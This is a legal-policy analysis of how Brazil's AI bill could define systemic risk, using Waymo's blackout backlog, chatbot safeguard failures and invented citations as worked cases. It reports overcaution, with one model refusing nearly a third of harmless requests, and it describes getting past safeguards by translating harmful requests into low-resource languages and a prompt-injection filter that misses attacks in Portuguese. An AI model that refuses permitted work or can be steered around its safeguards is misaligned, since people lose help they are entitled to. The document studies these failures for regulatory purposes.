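The best-documented example of a safeguard failing under unusual conditions involves driverless taxis. A robotaxi is not general-purpose generative AI, so item XXX would not cover it. The Brazilian bill instead treats autonomous vehicles as a high-risk use when they may significantly endanger people. The case therefore illustrates how a foreseeable condition can make harm worse, but it does not show how to apply the definition of systemic risk.

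Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests that a backlog formed, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

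In answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- From noon, some traffic lights failed, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to depots because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers slowed down.
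- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up the work of parking or recalling cars.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest staff had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

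*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The power cut put more obstacles in the way of ambulances and also increased the need for them. Emergency calls were about 40% above the daily average, and calls to the fire department were 58% above it.

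The sevenfold rise in incidents is only a rough measure of how much worse conditions were, because the city did not compare the number of trips on the two days. The city's count is also incomplete, since staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases of first responders moving a car, while the city had documented at least four.

A queue can explain how the same safeguard works in a small power cut and fails in a large one. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests from cars a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises the number to 40, the backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait an hour for an answer. Waymo's confirmation rules had worked in smaller outages. The company acknowledged that it had set them early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

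A social security agency could have the same problem if its chatbot passed doubtful claims to 20 clerks and a flood quadrupled the number of claims. The agency would still offer human review, but people would wait weeks for it.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. Most reports of incidents came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might therefore have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car as independent. Mobile networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's explanation concerns the backlog, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

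Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often. This shortens the queue, but cars also cross more dark junctions without a human check, and Waymo would need to show that they can do so safely.

### Long conversations with a chatbot

ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The model may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that violates its safeguards, because parts of its safety training can degrade as the conversation grows.

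This is a serious exacerbating factor if people in crisis tend to have long conversations, because the protection weakens for those who most need it. OpenAI did not publish separate failure rates for short and long conversations, so a regulator cannot yet include this factor in the formula. The company later reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates to detect danger that emerges gradually.

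The help ChatGPT offered people in distress also depended on where they lived. In August 2025, it directed Americans to the 988 crisis line and people in the UK to the Samaritans, but it referred users elsewhere, including Brazil, to an international directory, which added a step before they could reach anyone.

### Safety in Portuguese and other languages

Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English. In 2023, researchers translated unsafe requests into languages with little training data and got past one widely used model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes this result and a 2024 finding that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as prompts in languages with ample training data, even when users had no bad intent.

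More recent gaps are smaller but have not disappeared. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). By the rule of three, the English rate could be as high as 4%, which is still below 9.3%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, software translated the prompts and graded the answers, and it may have made mistakes.

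The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful requests in English and in translation, covering 60 languages in all. They also measured how often each model refused harmless requests. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in translation | Harmless requests refused |
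|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Olmo had a perfect score in English but the worst score of the five models in translation, while Llama did worse in English than in translation. A regulator therefore can't apply a standard correction to English results and has to ask for tests in the languages people use. GPT-OSS was safe in every language, but it refused nearly a third of harmless requests, which also harms people who need information about a right. The true refusal rate may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked requests as harmless.

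Averages can also hide large differences between languages. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), one model gave harmful answers to over 45% of prompts in Gujarati and Kannada, while the average for three models in English was 4.7%. Results in Hindi and Marathi were much more stable.

Portuguese has far more speakers and training data than most of the languages in these studies, but safeguards can still work poorly in it. A filter meant to stop users from manipulating AI tutors missed 73.5% of attacks in Brazilian Portuguese and 25.1% in English, according to *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026). Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested 14 models in English and Portuguese and found that a model's refusal rate for hate speech could also vary by up to 42% depending on the group targeted.

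Most of these studies measure responses to requests for harmful content. They don't measure how often a Portuguese speaker with an honest question about sickness benefit gets a wrong answer, which matters more for social rights. A developer could measure this by asking the same questions in each language and having native speakers grade the answers. Local questions are needed as well as translated ones, because Neuwinger and colleagues found that adding local organisations and events exposed failures that translated questions had missed.

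### What "reasonably foreseeable" covers

In law, an event is usually reasonably foreseeable if a competent person in the same position would have expected it, even if the company's own staff never thought of it. That person normally needs to foresee only the kind of event. For example, the managers of a hospital beside a river can expect a flood without being able to predict its date.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* adds a list of conditions that influence the risk. (A recital explains a law but does not create duties by itself.) The conditions are:

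- misuse;
- the model's reliability, fairness and security;
- its autonomy and its access to tools;
- new or combined modalities, such as text with images;
- how the developer releases and distributes it;
- whether someone can remove its guardrails;
- "other factors".

Nearly all of these describe the model or its release. Power cuts, children and long conversations would have to come under "other factors". The recital mentions democratic processes only as something a model can damage, and doesn't cover the fact that an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong voting deadline, does more harm in the week of an election.

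The Brazilian bill comes closest to addressing foreseeable conditions that make harm worse in Article 8, on human supervision of high-risk systems. In the translation published by Campos Thomaz, supervision must seek to prevent or minimise risks from normal use and from "reasonably foreseeable conditions of misuse". This doesn't apply to a general-purpose system unless one of its uses is high-risk, and it mentions misuse but not unusual circumstances. Someone who asks a chatbot for the nearest shelter during a flood is using it properly, so the reference to misuse doesn't cover them. A lawyer could argue that "normal use" includes use in a flood, but a drafter should make this explicit.

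Two definitions in Article 4 could help account for conditions that make harm worse, but Item XXX uses neither. "Context of use" includes a system's conditions of use, though only for the use its makers intended. "Vulnerability" covers people at a disadvantage because of cognitive, social, ethnic, economic or age conditions, "among others". Those last words leave room for someone in a temporary crisis or a speaker of a poorly supported language, though the definition mentions neither.

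### Foreseeable by whom, and when

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout was a "novel challenge". The city replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, however companies describe them. It also had evidence of an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

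The city is clearly right about the hotline, since Waymo had six months to fix a problem it had already seen. The backlog of requests is less clear-cut because the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Still, Waymo knew how many cars it had and how often they sent help requests at dark signals, so it could have estimated the demand in a larger blackout.

The developer and deployer of a general-purpose model know about different conditions that could make harm worse. The developer can discover that safeguards weaken in long conversations, while a hospital using the model knows that floods close the road to the next nearest hospital. A legal test based only on what the developer could foresee would omit the flooding. A better test would include what the developer and deployer could each learn by asking the other.

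A court should ask what the company could have known when it last had a reasonable chance to act, because harm can seem more foreseeable after an accident than it was before. A developer that released a chatbot in 2023 might not have known that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but any competent developer would have known this after OpenAI's statement in August 2025.

What a company can foresee also changes after release. In 2026, OpenAI described an internal model, designed to work autonomously for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways earlier tests had not detected. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. A company should likewise update its list of foreseeable conditions after each incident, including incidents at other companies.

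### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

A developer's duty can be limited to how its system behaves during a flood or an election, with each company responsible for the part it controls. This addresses the objection that developers don't control the weather or the electoral calendar. A company in California cannot prevent a flood in Porto Alegre, and may not even know that a clinic there uses its model. If the law made it pay for every loss in the flood, it might stop selling to clinics.

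| Condition | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut or network failure | Test and document what the system does when it loses a connection | Keep a manual procedure and enough staff to use it |
| Election | Test answers about voting rules before the campaign | Send users to the electoral court's official information |
| Crisis in a long conversation | Train and test the model on long conversations | Offer a quick way to reach a person |
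| Poorly supported language | Publish error rates by language | Provide human help in languages with high error rates |

California has adopted a similar division for autonomous vehicles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials decide when an area becomes an emergency zone. Companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes and must answer first responders within 30 seconds, but no one is held responsible for the emergency itself. The department can restrict a company's fleet size, or the places and weather in which its cars operate.

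These rules omit some measures that experts and the city wanted. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules to ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, arguing that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". Waymo opposed new rules on the event in that proceeding. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on disaster planning.

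Article 18 of the Brazilian bill divides duties for high-risk systems. Deployers must document and test the system, developers must give them the information they need, and each is responsible only for the phase it controls. Article 30 does not divide duties this way, so a hospital that uses a model with systemic risk would have to prepare for a power cut only if its use of the model was also high-risk.

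When duties are divided, a task can fall to whoever happens to be present. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo and city officials agreed at a hearing on the blackout that companies relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars. For each condition, someone has to be responsible if the first plan fails. If a benefits chatbot stops working in a flood, the agency should know in advance which office will take the claims and who will staff it.

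Small deployers would not have the resources to plan for every condition, but the formula helps them choose which ones to plan for. In the earlier example, a condition that accounts for 0.01% of uses and has ten times the normal harm rate adds only 0.001 harms per million to the average. A regulator could reasonably ignore it, unless those uses all come from one group that has no alternative service.

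## Writing the four criteria into law and testing them on cases

Adding the four criteria to item XXX as a list would be a mistake, because they serve different purposes. Reach and spread help determine whether a risk is systemic. Exacerbating factors, such as floods and elections, change the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Under-reporting affects only how far an official can trust a low count as evidence.

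If under-reporting were a criterion of systemic risk, a spelling corrector would meet it because hardly anyone reports a clumsy suggestion, while a medical chatbot with an excellent complaints service would not. The list of criteria would also omit severity, which matters most to the people harmed.

### Four ways to combine the criteria

| Rule | Who has to prove what | Predictability | Includes too much | Includes too little |
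|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four required | The regulator proves all four | Low near the boundary, because there are four points to dispute | Very little | Serious harms that people report reliably, or that occur in ordinary conditions |
| Any one enough | The regulator proves one | High, because nearly every system qualifies | Popular harmless tools | Almost nothing |
| Weighted assessment | The regulator justifies a score | Low until it has published many decisions | Systems that score highly on popularity alone | Grave harm to a small group |
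| Presumption the developer can rebut | The regulator proves that the system passed a threshold, and the developer proves that the risk is not systemic | High at the threshold, lower in the rebuttal | Popular harmless tools, until they rebut | Systems just below the threshold, unless the regulator can add them |

The first two rules magnify officials' mistakes. Suppose officials judge each criterion correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent. If the law requires all four criteria, they will recognise a system that meets all of them about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If one is enough, they will wrongly label about 34% of the systems that meet none as posing systemic risk.

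A weighted score can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose each criterion is worth up to 10 points and a system needs 20 in total to qualify. A spelling corrector might get 10 for reach, 1 for spread, 8 for under-reporting and 2 for exacerbating factors, a total of 21. A benefits model that misunderstands nearly every speaker of an Indigenous language might get 1, 2, 9 and 7, a total of 19. The spelling corrector would qualify despite being harmless, while the dangerous benefits model would fall one point short. Different weights would fix this pair but could put another in the wrong order.

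The digital markets bill that Brazil's Chamber passed on 3 December is a recent precedent for requiring several criteria together. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* describes two stages. Cade can examine a company for "systemic relevance" only if its revenue passes a cut-off of R$50 billion worldwide and R$5 billion in Brazil. Cade must then find that the company controls a digital ecosystem, or access to one, and has every feature on a further list, including market power from network effects and a position that makes other businesses dependent on it. A drafter should copy the two stages but not the requirement to meet every criterion, because the four AI criteria often don't occur together, as the features of a dominant platform tend to.

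A rebuttable presumption is the best of the four rules. The ANPD would only have to show that a count exceeds a threshold, such as the number of Brazilians who use a system or the number of people who rely on public services that use it. The developer would then have to prove that the risk is not systemic, because it has the test results and conversation records. The maker of a spelling corrector could do this in a few pages. The ANPD could still classify a system below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would have to prove the whole case itself.

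Brazilian lawyers are already familiar with reversing the burden of proof. *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide from the Minas Gerais industry federation (FIEMG), explains that Article 37 of the bill lets a judge do this in a damages case if the victim is in a weak position or the system's characteristics make proof excessively difficult.

Before release, the developer would have to forecast the system's first-year use, and would repeat the assessment if actual use exceeded the forecast. Training compute could serve as a second trigger for new models. Both triggers belong in Article 29, on the preliminary assessment, because they determine who has to prove something without changing the definition of systemic risk.

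### What belongs in the statute

Congress should decide what systemic risk means, which rights the definition protects, who has to prove what, and how the ANPD may change the numbers used to apply it. The ANPD can set those numbers, the test methods and the list of conditions to test, because these will need to change as people use AI in new ways.

Any measure of scale in the statute would partly restore the large-scale criterion that the Senate removed. That criterion could have helped define systemic risk. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the report that removed it also introduced the duties based on systemic risk.

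Congress could limit the ANPD's discretion by giving it a range, such as 5 million to 20 million people for the user threshold. The digital markets bill instead puts exact sums in the statute and adjusts them each year for inflation. Exact figures are more predictable, but a user count can't be adjusted for inflation, and Congress could take years to correct a bad number.

The number of people harmed needs a separate scale from the number of users. A regulation might, for example, treat ten deaths a year as "many" but require 5,000 cases in which people wrongly lose a benefit for months. The ANPD should publish its own thresholds before it assesses any system, after the same public consultation and impact analysis that Article 16 requires for new high-risk uses. Congress should also write default numbers into the statute so that the definition can operate before the ANPD acts.

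### A model clause

The following clause is this reference's own illustration. Nobody has proposed it to Congress.

> "Systemic risk" means the reasonably foreseeable possibility that the outputs, actions or unavailability of a general-purpose or generative AI system, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, will contribute to serious harm to individual, collective, social or political fundamental rights, where that harm (a) affects many people, or a substantial part of a protected group or of the people who depend on an essential service; or (b) spreads beyond the people first affected and disrupts an essential service or a democratic process. Any assessment of this risk must consider foreseeable conditions that make the harm more likely or more severe, the safeguards in place, and the limits of tests and reports in detecting harm.

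| Phrase | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "reasonably foreseeable possibility" | Covers harm that has not happened yet but excludes far-fetched harm |
| "outputs, actions or unavailability" | Covers wrong answers, what an agent does on other computers, and a service that stops |
| "general-purpose or generative" | Makes either description enough |
| "intended use or foreseeable misuse" | Removes any need to prove what the developer intended |
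| "contribute to" | Covers harm that also has other causes, such as a fraudster's decision |
| "serious harm" | Excludes minor losses, however many people suffer them |
| "individual, collective, social or political" | Adds the two kinds of rights that item XXX omits |
| "many people" | Measures reach as a total |
| "a substantial part of a protected group" | Measures reach as a share, so that a small community counts |
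| "the people who depend on an essential service" | Protects people who have no alternative provider |
| "spreads beyond the people first affected" | Covers cascades that begin with only a few people |
| "disrupts an essential service or a democratic process" | Names what the law protects, as finance does with the banking system |
| "foreseeable conditions" | Brings floods, elections and long conversations into the estimate |
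| "the safeguards in place" | Tells the developer to assess the system as people will actually use it |
| "the limits of tests and reports" | Prevents a developer from treating an empty register as proof of safety |

Under this clause, a chatbot's disclosure of one patient's diagnosis is not a systemic risk, but wrong advice that causes thousands of people to lose their sickness benefit is. The clause still leaves a good deal to judgement because "contribute to" is broad, and a court could stretch it to cover a model that played a trivial part in a harm. The requirements of seriousness and of scale or spread limit this danger but don't remove it.

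A definition of systemic risk cannot extend the law to activities that Article 1 excludes. In the National Congress (2024) text, Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but tests under real conditions must comply. A company may believe it is running an isolated test when its agent is already acting on other people's computers, as OpenAI's did this summer. Congress could add that a test takes place under real conditions once the system can affect anyone outside the company.

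### Five cases

The verdicts in the table are about whether each risk is systemic. Under the AI Act, a model's provider may already have extra duties because of the model's training compute, whether or not a particular risk is systemic.

| Case | Item XXX | AI Act, Article 3 | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat assistant's update harms users in crisis | Yes: it affects the rights to life and health | Doubtful: less advanced models can cause the same harm | Yes, if many people foreseeably suffer serious harm |
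| One language model screens applicants for many employers | Probably, if the label attaches to the underlying model | Probably, if the model is among the most advanced | Yes, if it wrongly rejects a substantial part of a protected group |
| Lawyers file invented citations in court | Yes on a literal reading, even for one filing | Doubtful: advanced models tend to make fewer such errors | Not on isolated filings, but yes if many rulings foreseeably rely on them |
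| A tool that only clones voices | Depends on whether "and" requires both descriptions | No: the tool is not general-purpose | Yes, if large-scale fraud is foreseeable |
| A cloud outage stops AI services | Doubtful: the harm arises from the cloud service | No: the harm does not depend on advanced capabilities | Yes for an AI system that an essential service relies on, but no for the cloud company itself |

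#### The chat assistant

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how quickly the number of people affected can grow. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Six months later, OpenAI published data showing that about 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, about 750,000 users would have shown such signs each week in April. An update that gave harmful answers to an extra 1% of them would affect 7,500 people a week. A developer cannot assume that all 7,500 would suffer serious harm, but it would have good reason to investigate before release.

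Some Brazilian lawyers expect the bill's prohibitions to cover cases like this. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) write in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that it would be illegal to distribute language models that can imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour. They give the example of a 14-year-old American who died after compulsive use of a chatbot. But Article 13 bans systems whose purpose is to induce such behaviour, and a developer that releases a careless update has no such purpose. The systemic-risk label would matter more then, because it doesn't depend on intention.

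The clause applies to updates as well as new products, but only if the developer has to reassess the system when it changes. Article 29 should therefore require a new assessment before any update that could substantially alter how the system treats people.

#### The shared hiring model

A tool that only screens CVs has one purpose, so its vendor could argue that it is not a general-purpose system even if it runs on a general-purpose model. The label would then apply to that model's developer. The vendor and employers would still have duties, because the bill lists recruitment and candidate screening as high-risk uses.

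Those duties could miss the total harm. Suppose a model screens applicants for 200 employers, and 20,000 of the applicants have disabilities. If it wrongly rejects 30% of them, that is 6,000 people, but an average of only 30 per employer. An employer that assesses its own hiring may attribute 30 cases to chance, while the model's developer could test for the fault directly.

The clause requires harm to a right, so a regulator would need evidence that the rejections were wrong or discriminatory. Showing that the models reject the same people would not be enough, because they may all be correctly rejecting applicants who lack a required licence.

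#### Invented citations

In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. That year, Brazil's National Council of Justice began investigating a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The Brazilian case is more worrying because a judge normally catches a lawyer's mistake, but a mistake in the judge's own ruling may stand unless someone appeals.

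Any count of such cases is a minimum, since it includes only the citations that someone checked. To estimate the harm, a regulator would also need to know how many go unnoticed. Suppose Brazilian lawyers use chatbots for a million filings a year, 1% of these contain an invented precedent, and opponents or judges catch 95% of the 10,000 affected filings. The other 500 would go unnoticed, and if the false precedent changed the result in a tenth of them, 50 cases a year would end wrongly.

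Whether 50 is "many" depends on the number the ANPD sets and on what people lose. Fifty wrongful prison sentences would be much worse than fifty small contract disputes. Lacking a lawyer is an exacerbating factor, because people without one are less able to check whether a precedent exists. By contrast, item XXX gives a judge no reason to distinguish a single bad filing from a general failure in the courts.

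#### The voice-cloning tool

Readers of the bill disagree about whether a system has to be both general-purpose and generative. Zanatta and Rielli, directors of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, summarise item XXX as covering general-purpose "or" generative systems. DataGuidance's summary refers to "a general-purpose, generative AI system", which suggests both must apply.

In May 2024 the ANPD, the future regulator, proposed replacing the bill's types of AI system with the single category "general purpose AI system", according to DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024). A definition of systemic risk based on that category would exclude a tool that only clones voices, however many fraudsters used it.

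The model clause includes the tool because it is generative and fraud is a foreseeable misuse. Scale still matters, because if people make two million cloned recordings a year and fraudsters use 0.5% of them, that is 10,000 recordings. A regulator would need evidence from banks and the police to estimate the percentage, and the developer might have little to add beyond its checks on whether the speaker consented.

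Covering this tool could also bring a very small company under Article 30. The ANPD could simplify the company's paperwork under Article 33, but should still require it to document tests for misuse, because the number of people a voice tool can deceive depends little on how many employees the company has.

#### The cloud outage

Suppose a cloud failure disables the triage model at 300 public clinics for six hours. If each clinic receives ten patients an hour, nurses have to sort 18,000 people by hand. Patients may come to harm if the clinics no longer have enough trained staff, even though the model has given nobody a wrong answer.

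Item XXX is unclear here because the harm arises from the cloud service rather than the AI system. Article 1 also excludes AI systems used in services that only provide infrastructure for storing and transporting data. A cloud company that runs the model on its own chips does more than that, so it could not safely rely on the exclusion.

There is a reasonable case for leaving outages to other laws, because the same failure would stop ordinary booking software, and a law that covered only the AI product would treat similar harms differently. Congress could do this by deleting "or unavailability" from the model clause. The argument for keeping those words is that clinics may have cut staff because the AI model was reliable. The developer knows how the system behaves when it loses its connection, and clinics need that information to prepare.

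### What Brazilian organisations have asked for

The Chamber has many texts to reconcile. On 1 October the AI bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A Chamber committee has also approved a separate AI bill, PL 2668/2025, which must pass three more committees. Grupo de Diarios América's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no 'existencial'*, reprinted from the newspaper O Globo, says this bill defines high-risk AI by its potential harm to fundamental rights, safety, health, democracy and "other relevant public interests". The last phrase would be even harder to apply than item XXX's "significant impact".

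#### Industry

FIEMG's guide has several authors, who take different positions. Its chapter on liability objects that Congress took the concepts of "high risk" and "excessive risk" from foreign models, chiefly the EU's, without adapting them to Brazilian law. It warns that a parallel liability regime could lead to conflicting interpretations and legal uncertainty, and suggests that a special law may be unnecessary because the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code already cover dangerous activities and defective products. The chapter on governance calls the bill's technical requirements challenging but concludes that regulation is necessary.

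These objections are not directly about item XXX, but the concern about legal certainty still applies because "systemic risk" is also an imported term. One possible response is to add a sentence to the model clause saying that the label does not by itself decide civil liability. A judge could still use the developer's documents as evidence, but would apply the ordinary rules on fault and defects.

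FIEMG notes that human review of every automated decision could be expensive and complex, and accepts this as a reason to limit the right to review to systems with greater impact. The same reasoning supports a threshold for the duties in Article 30. FIEMG also regrets that senators did not use the bill to debate compulsory insurance, which could compensate victims and make companies' costs more predictable. Insurers would need the same estimates of reach and correlation as the regulator, though insurance would not change the definition of systemic risk.

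Not all industry groups have opposed the bill. According to Zanatta and Rielli, when Gomes presented his report to the Senate committee in December 2024, he cited support from Febraban, which represents banks, and FIESP, São Paulo's industry federation. They also report that he had earlier removed protections for workers at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. Delay also makes things difficult for companies. In July, Startupi described a regulatory vacuum in which companies also had to adapt to strict electoral court rules for the 2026 elections.

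#### CGI.br

CGI.br wants the preliminary assessment to be simple but compulsory for every AI system. A company would compare its system with the legal categories, perhaps using a template from the regulator. Small firms and low-impact systems would have an easier procedure. The committee also wants regulators to be able to add high-risk uses, as long as the statute fixes the criteria and companies have time to adapt. It opposes automatic or open-ended additions without an explicit technical justification.

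CGI.br's note proposes no new wording for item XXX. Applying its position on high-risk uses to the model clause would put more criteria in the statute and require a transition period whenever the ANPD changed a number. The statutory range for the user threshold would partly address this concern.

CGI.br's comments on Grok support the clause's treatment of misuse. CGI.br accepts that xAI did not design the chatbot to produce abusive images, but argues that someone must answer for the "systemic effects" of its permissive design. It proposes letting regulators ban a system whose developer repeatedly fails to prevent prohibited uses. The clause would apply earlier, when such misuse first becomes foreseeable, but with much milder consequences.

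#### Data Privacy Brasil

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) repeats item XXX word for word in its proposals to the Chamber, including the "and" that two of the organization's directors had rendered as "or" the year before. If even specialists who helped prepare the original bill can read the phrase more broadly, Congress should not leave its meaning to the courts.

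The organisation would add a definition of "vulnerable group", meaning people at greater risk of disproportionate harm from AI because of characteristics such as age, disability, ethnicity or economic condition. The term could replace "protected group" in the model clause and would probably cover speakers of an Indigenous language. But the definition partly depends on a group's risk of harm, so the ANPD would still need to publish a list of groups in advance.

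Data Privacy Brasil also wants the law to set out the procedure for algorithmic impact assessments and to remove sector authorities' power to make rules about it. If Congress took the same approach to systemic risk, more of the test methods would move from regulation into the statute. Companies would face fewer conflicting rules, but outdated methods would be harder to replace.

#### Coalizão Direitos na Rede

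In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, calls for a compulsory preliminary assessment, with a simplified version or exemption for microenterprises, small firms and startups. But it wants small companies that offer high-risk systems to have the same duties as large ones. Otherwise, it fears, small companies could develop risky systems under lighter rules and large groups could then buy them.

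The same argument would support the model clause's lack of a size exemption. It would also support letting the ANPD label systems below the user threshold, since a small company's product can reach millions of people soon after a takeover.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's strongest drafting point is that "with the purpose of" should be deleted from Article 13, because a company's purpose is subjective and hard to prove. The coalition warns that the current wording would allow tools that generate child sexual abuse material as long as nobody built them for that purpose. The model clause avoids this by referring to foreseeable misuse. The coalition also wants regulators to keep updating the high-risk list under criteria in the statute, which is close to CGI.br's position and compatible with setting the model clause's numbers by regulation.

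### Signs that a definition is failing

A definition can look clear on paper and still fail in use. The ANPD could check for several signs each year:

- *No system qualifies.* If 40 developers assess their systems and none reports systemic risk, the true share could still be as high as 7%. But if those 40 include the most widely used chatbots in the country, the definition is probably too narrow or the developers are applying it too leniently. The ANPD should assess a few of the largest systems itself.
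- *Every system qualifies.* If spelling correctors and medical chatbots have the same label, it no longer tells officials which documents to read first.
- *The label comes only after harm.* If most labelled systems already had a serious incident on record, nobody is applying the word "foreseeable".
- *User counts cluster just below the threshold.* Companies may be splitting products or changing how they count. The ANPD should then look at the combined use of systems that share a model.
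- *Rebuttals always succeed or always fail.* If they always succeed, the threshold catches the wrong systems or officials accept weak evidence. If they always fail, the presumption has become a fixed rule.
- *No case ever concerns a small group.* The ANPD may be measuring reach only as a national total.

The ANPD can also test whether officials understand the definition in the same way by giving the same files to two teams that work separately. If each team labelled 20% of systems at random as posing systemic risk, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²), mostly on systems that neither labelled. Agreement of 70% would therefore be barely better than chance, and the ANPD should find out which words the teams read differently before it uses the definition to impose a penalty.
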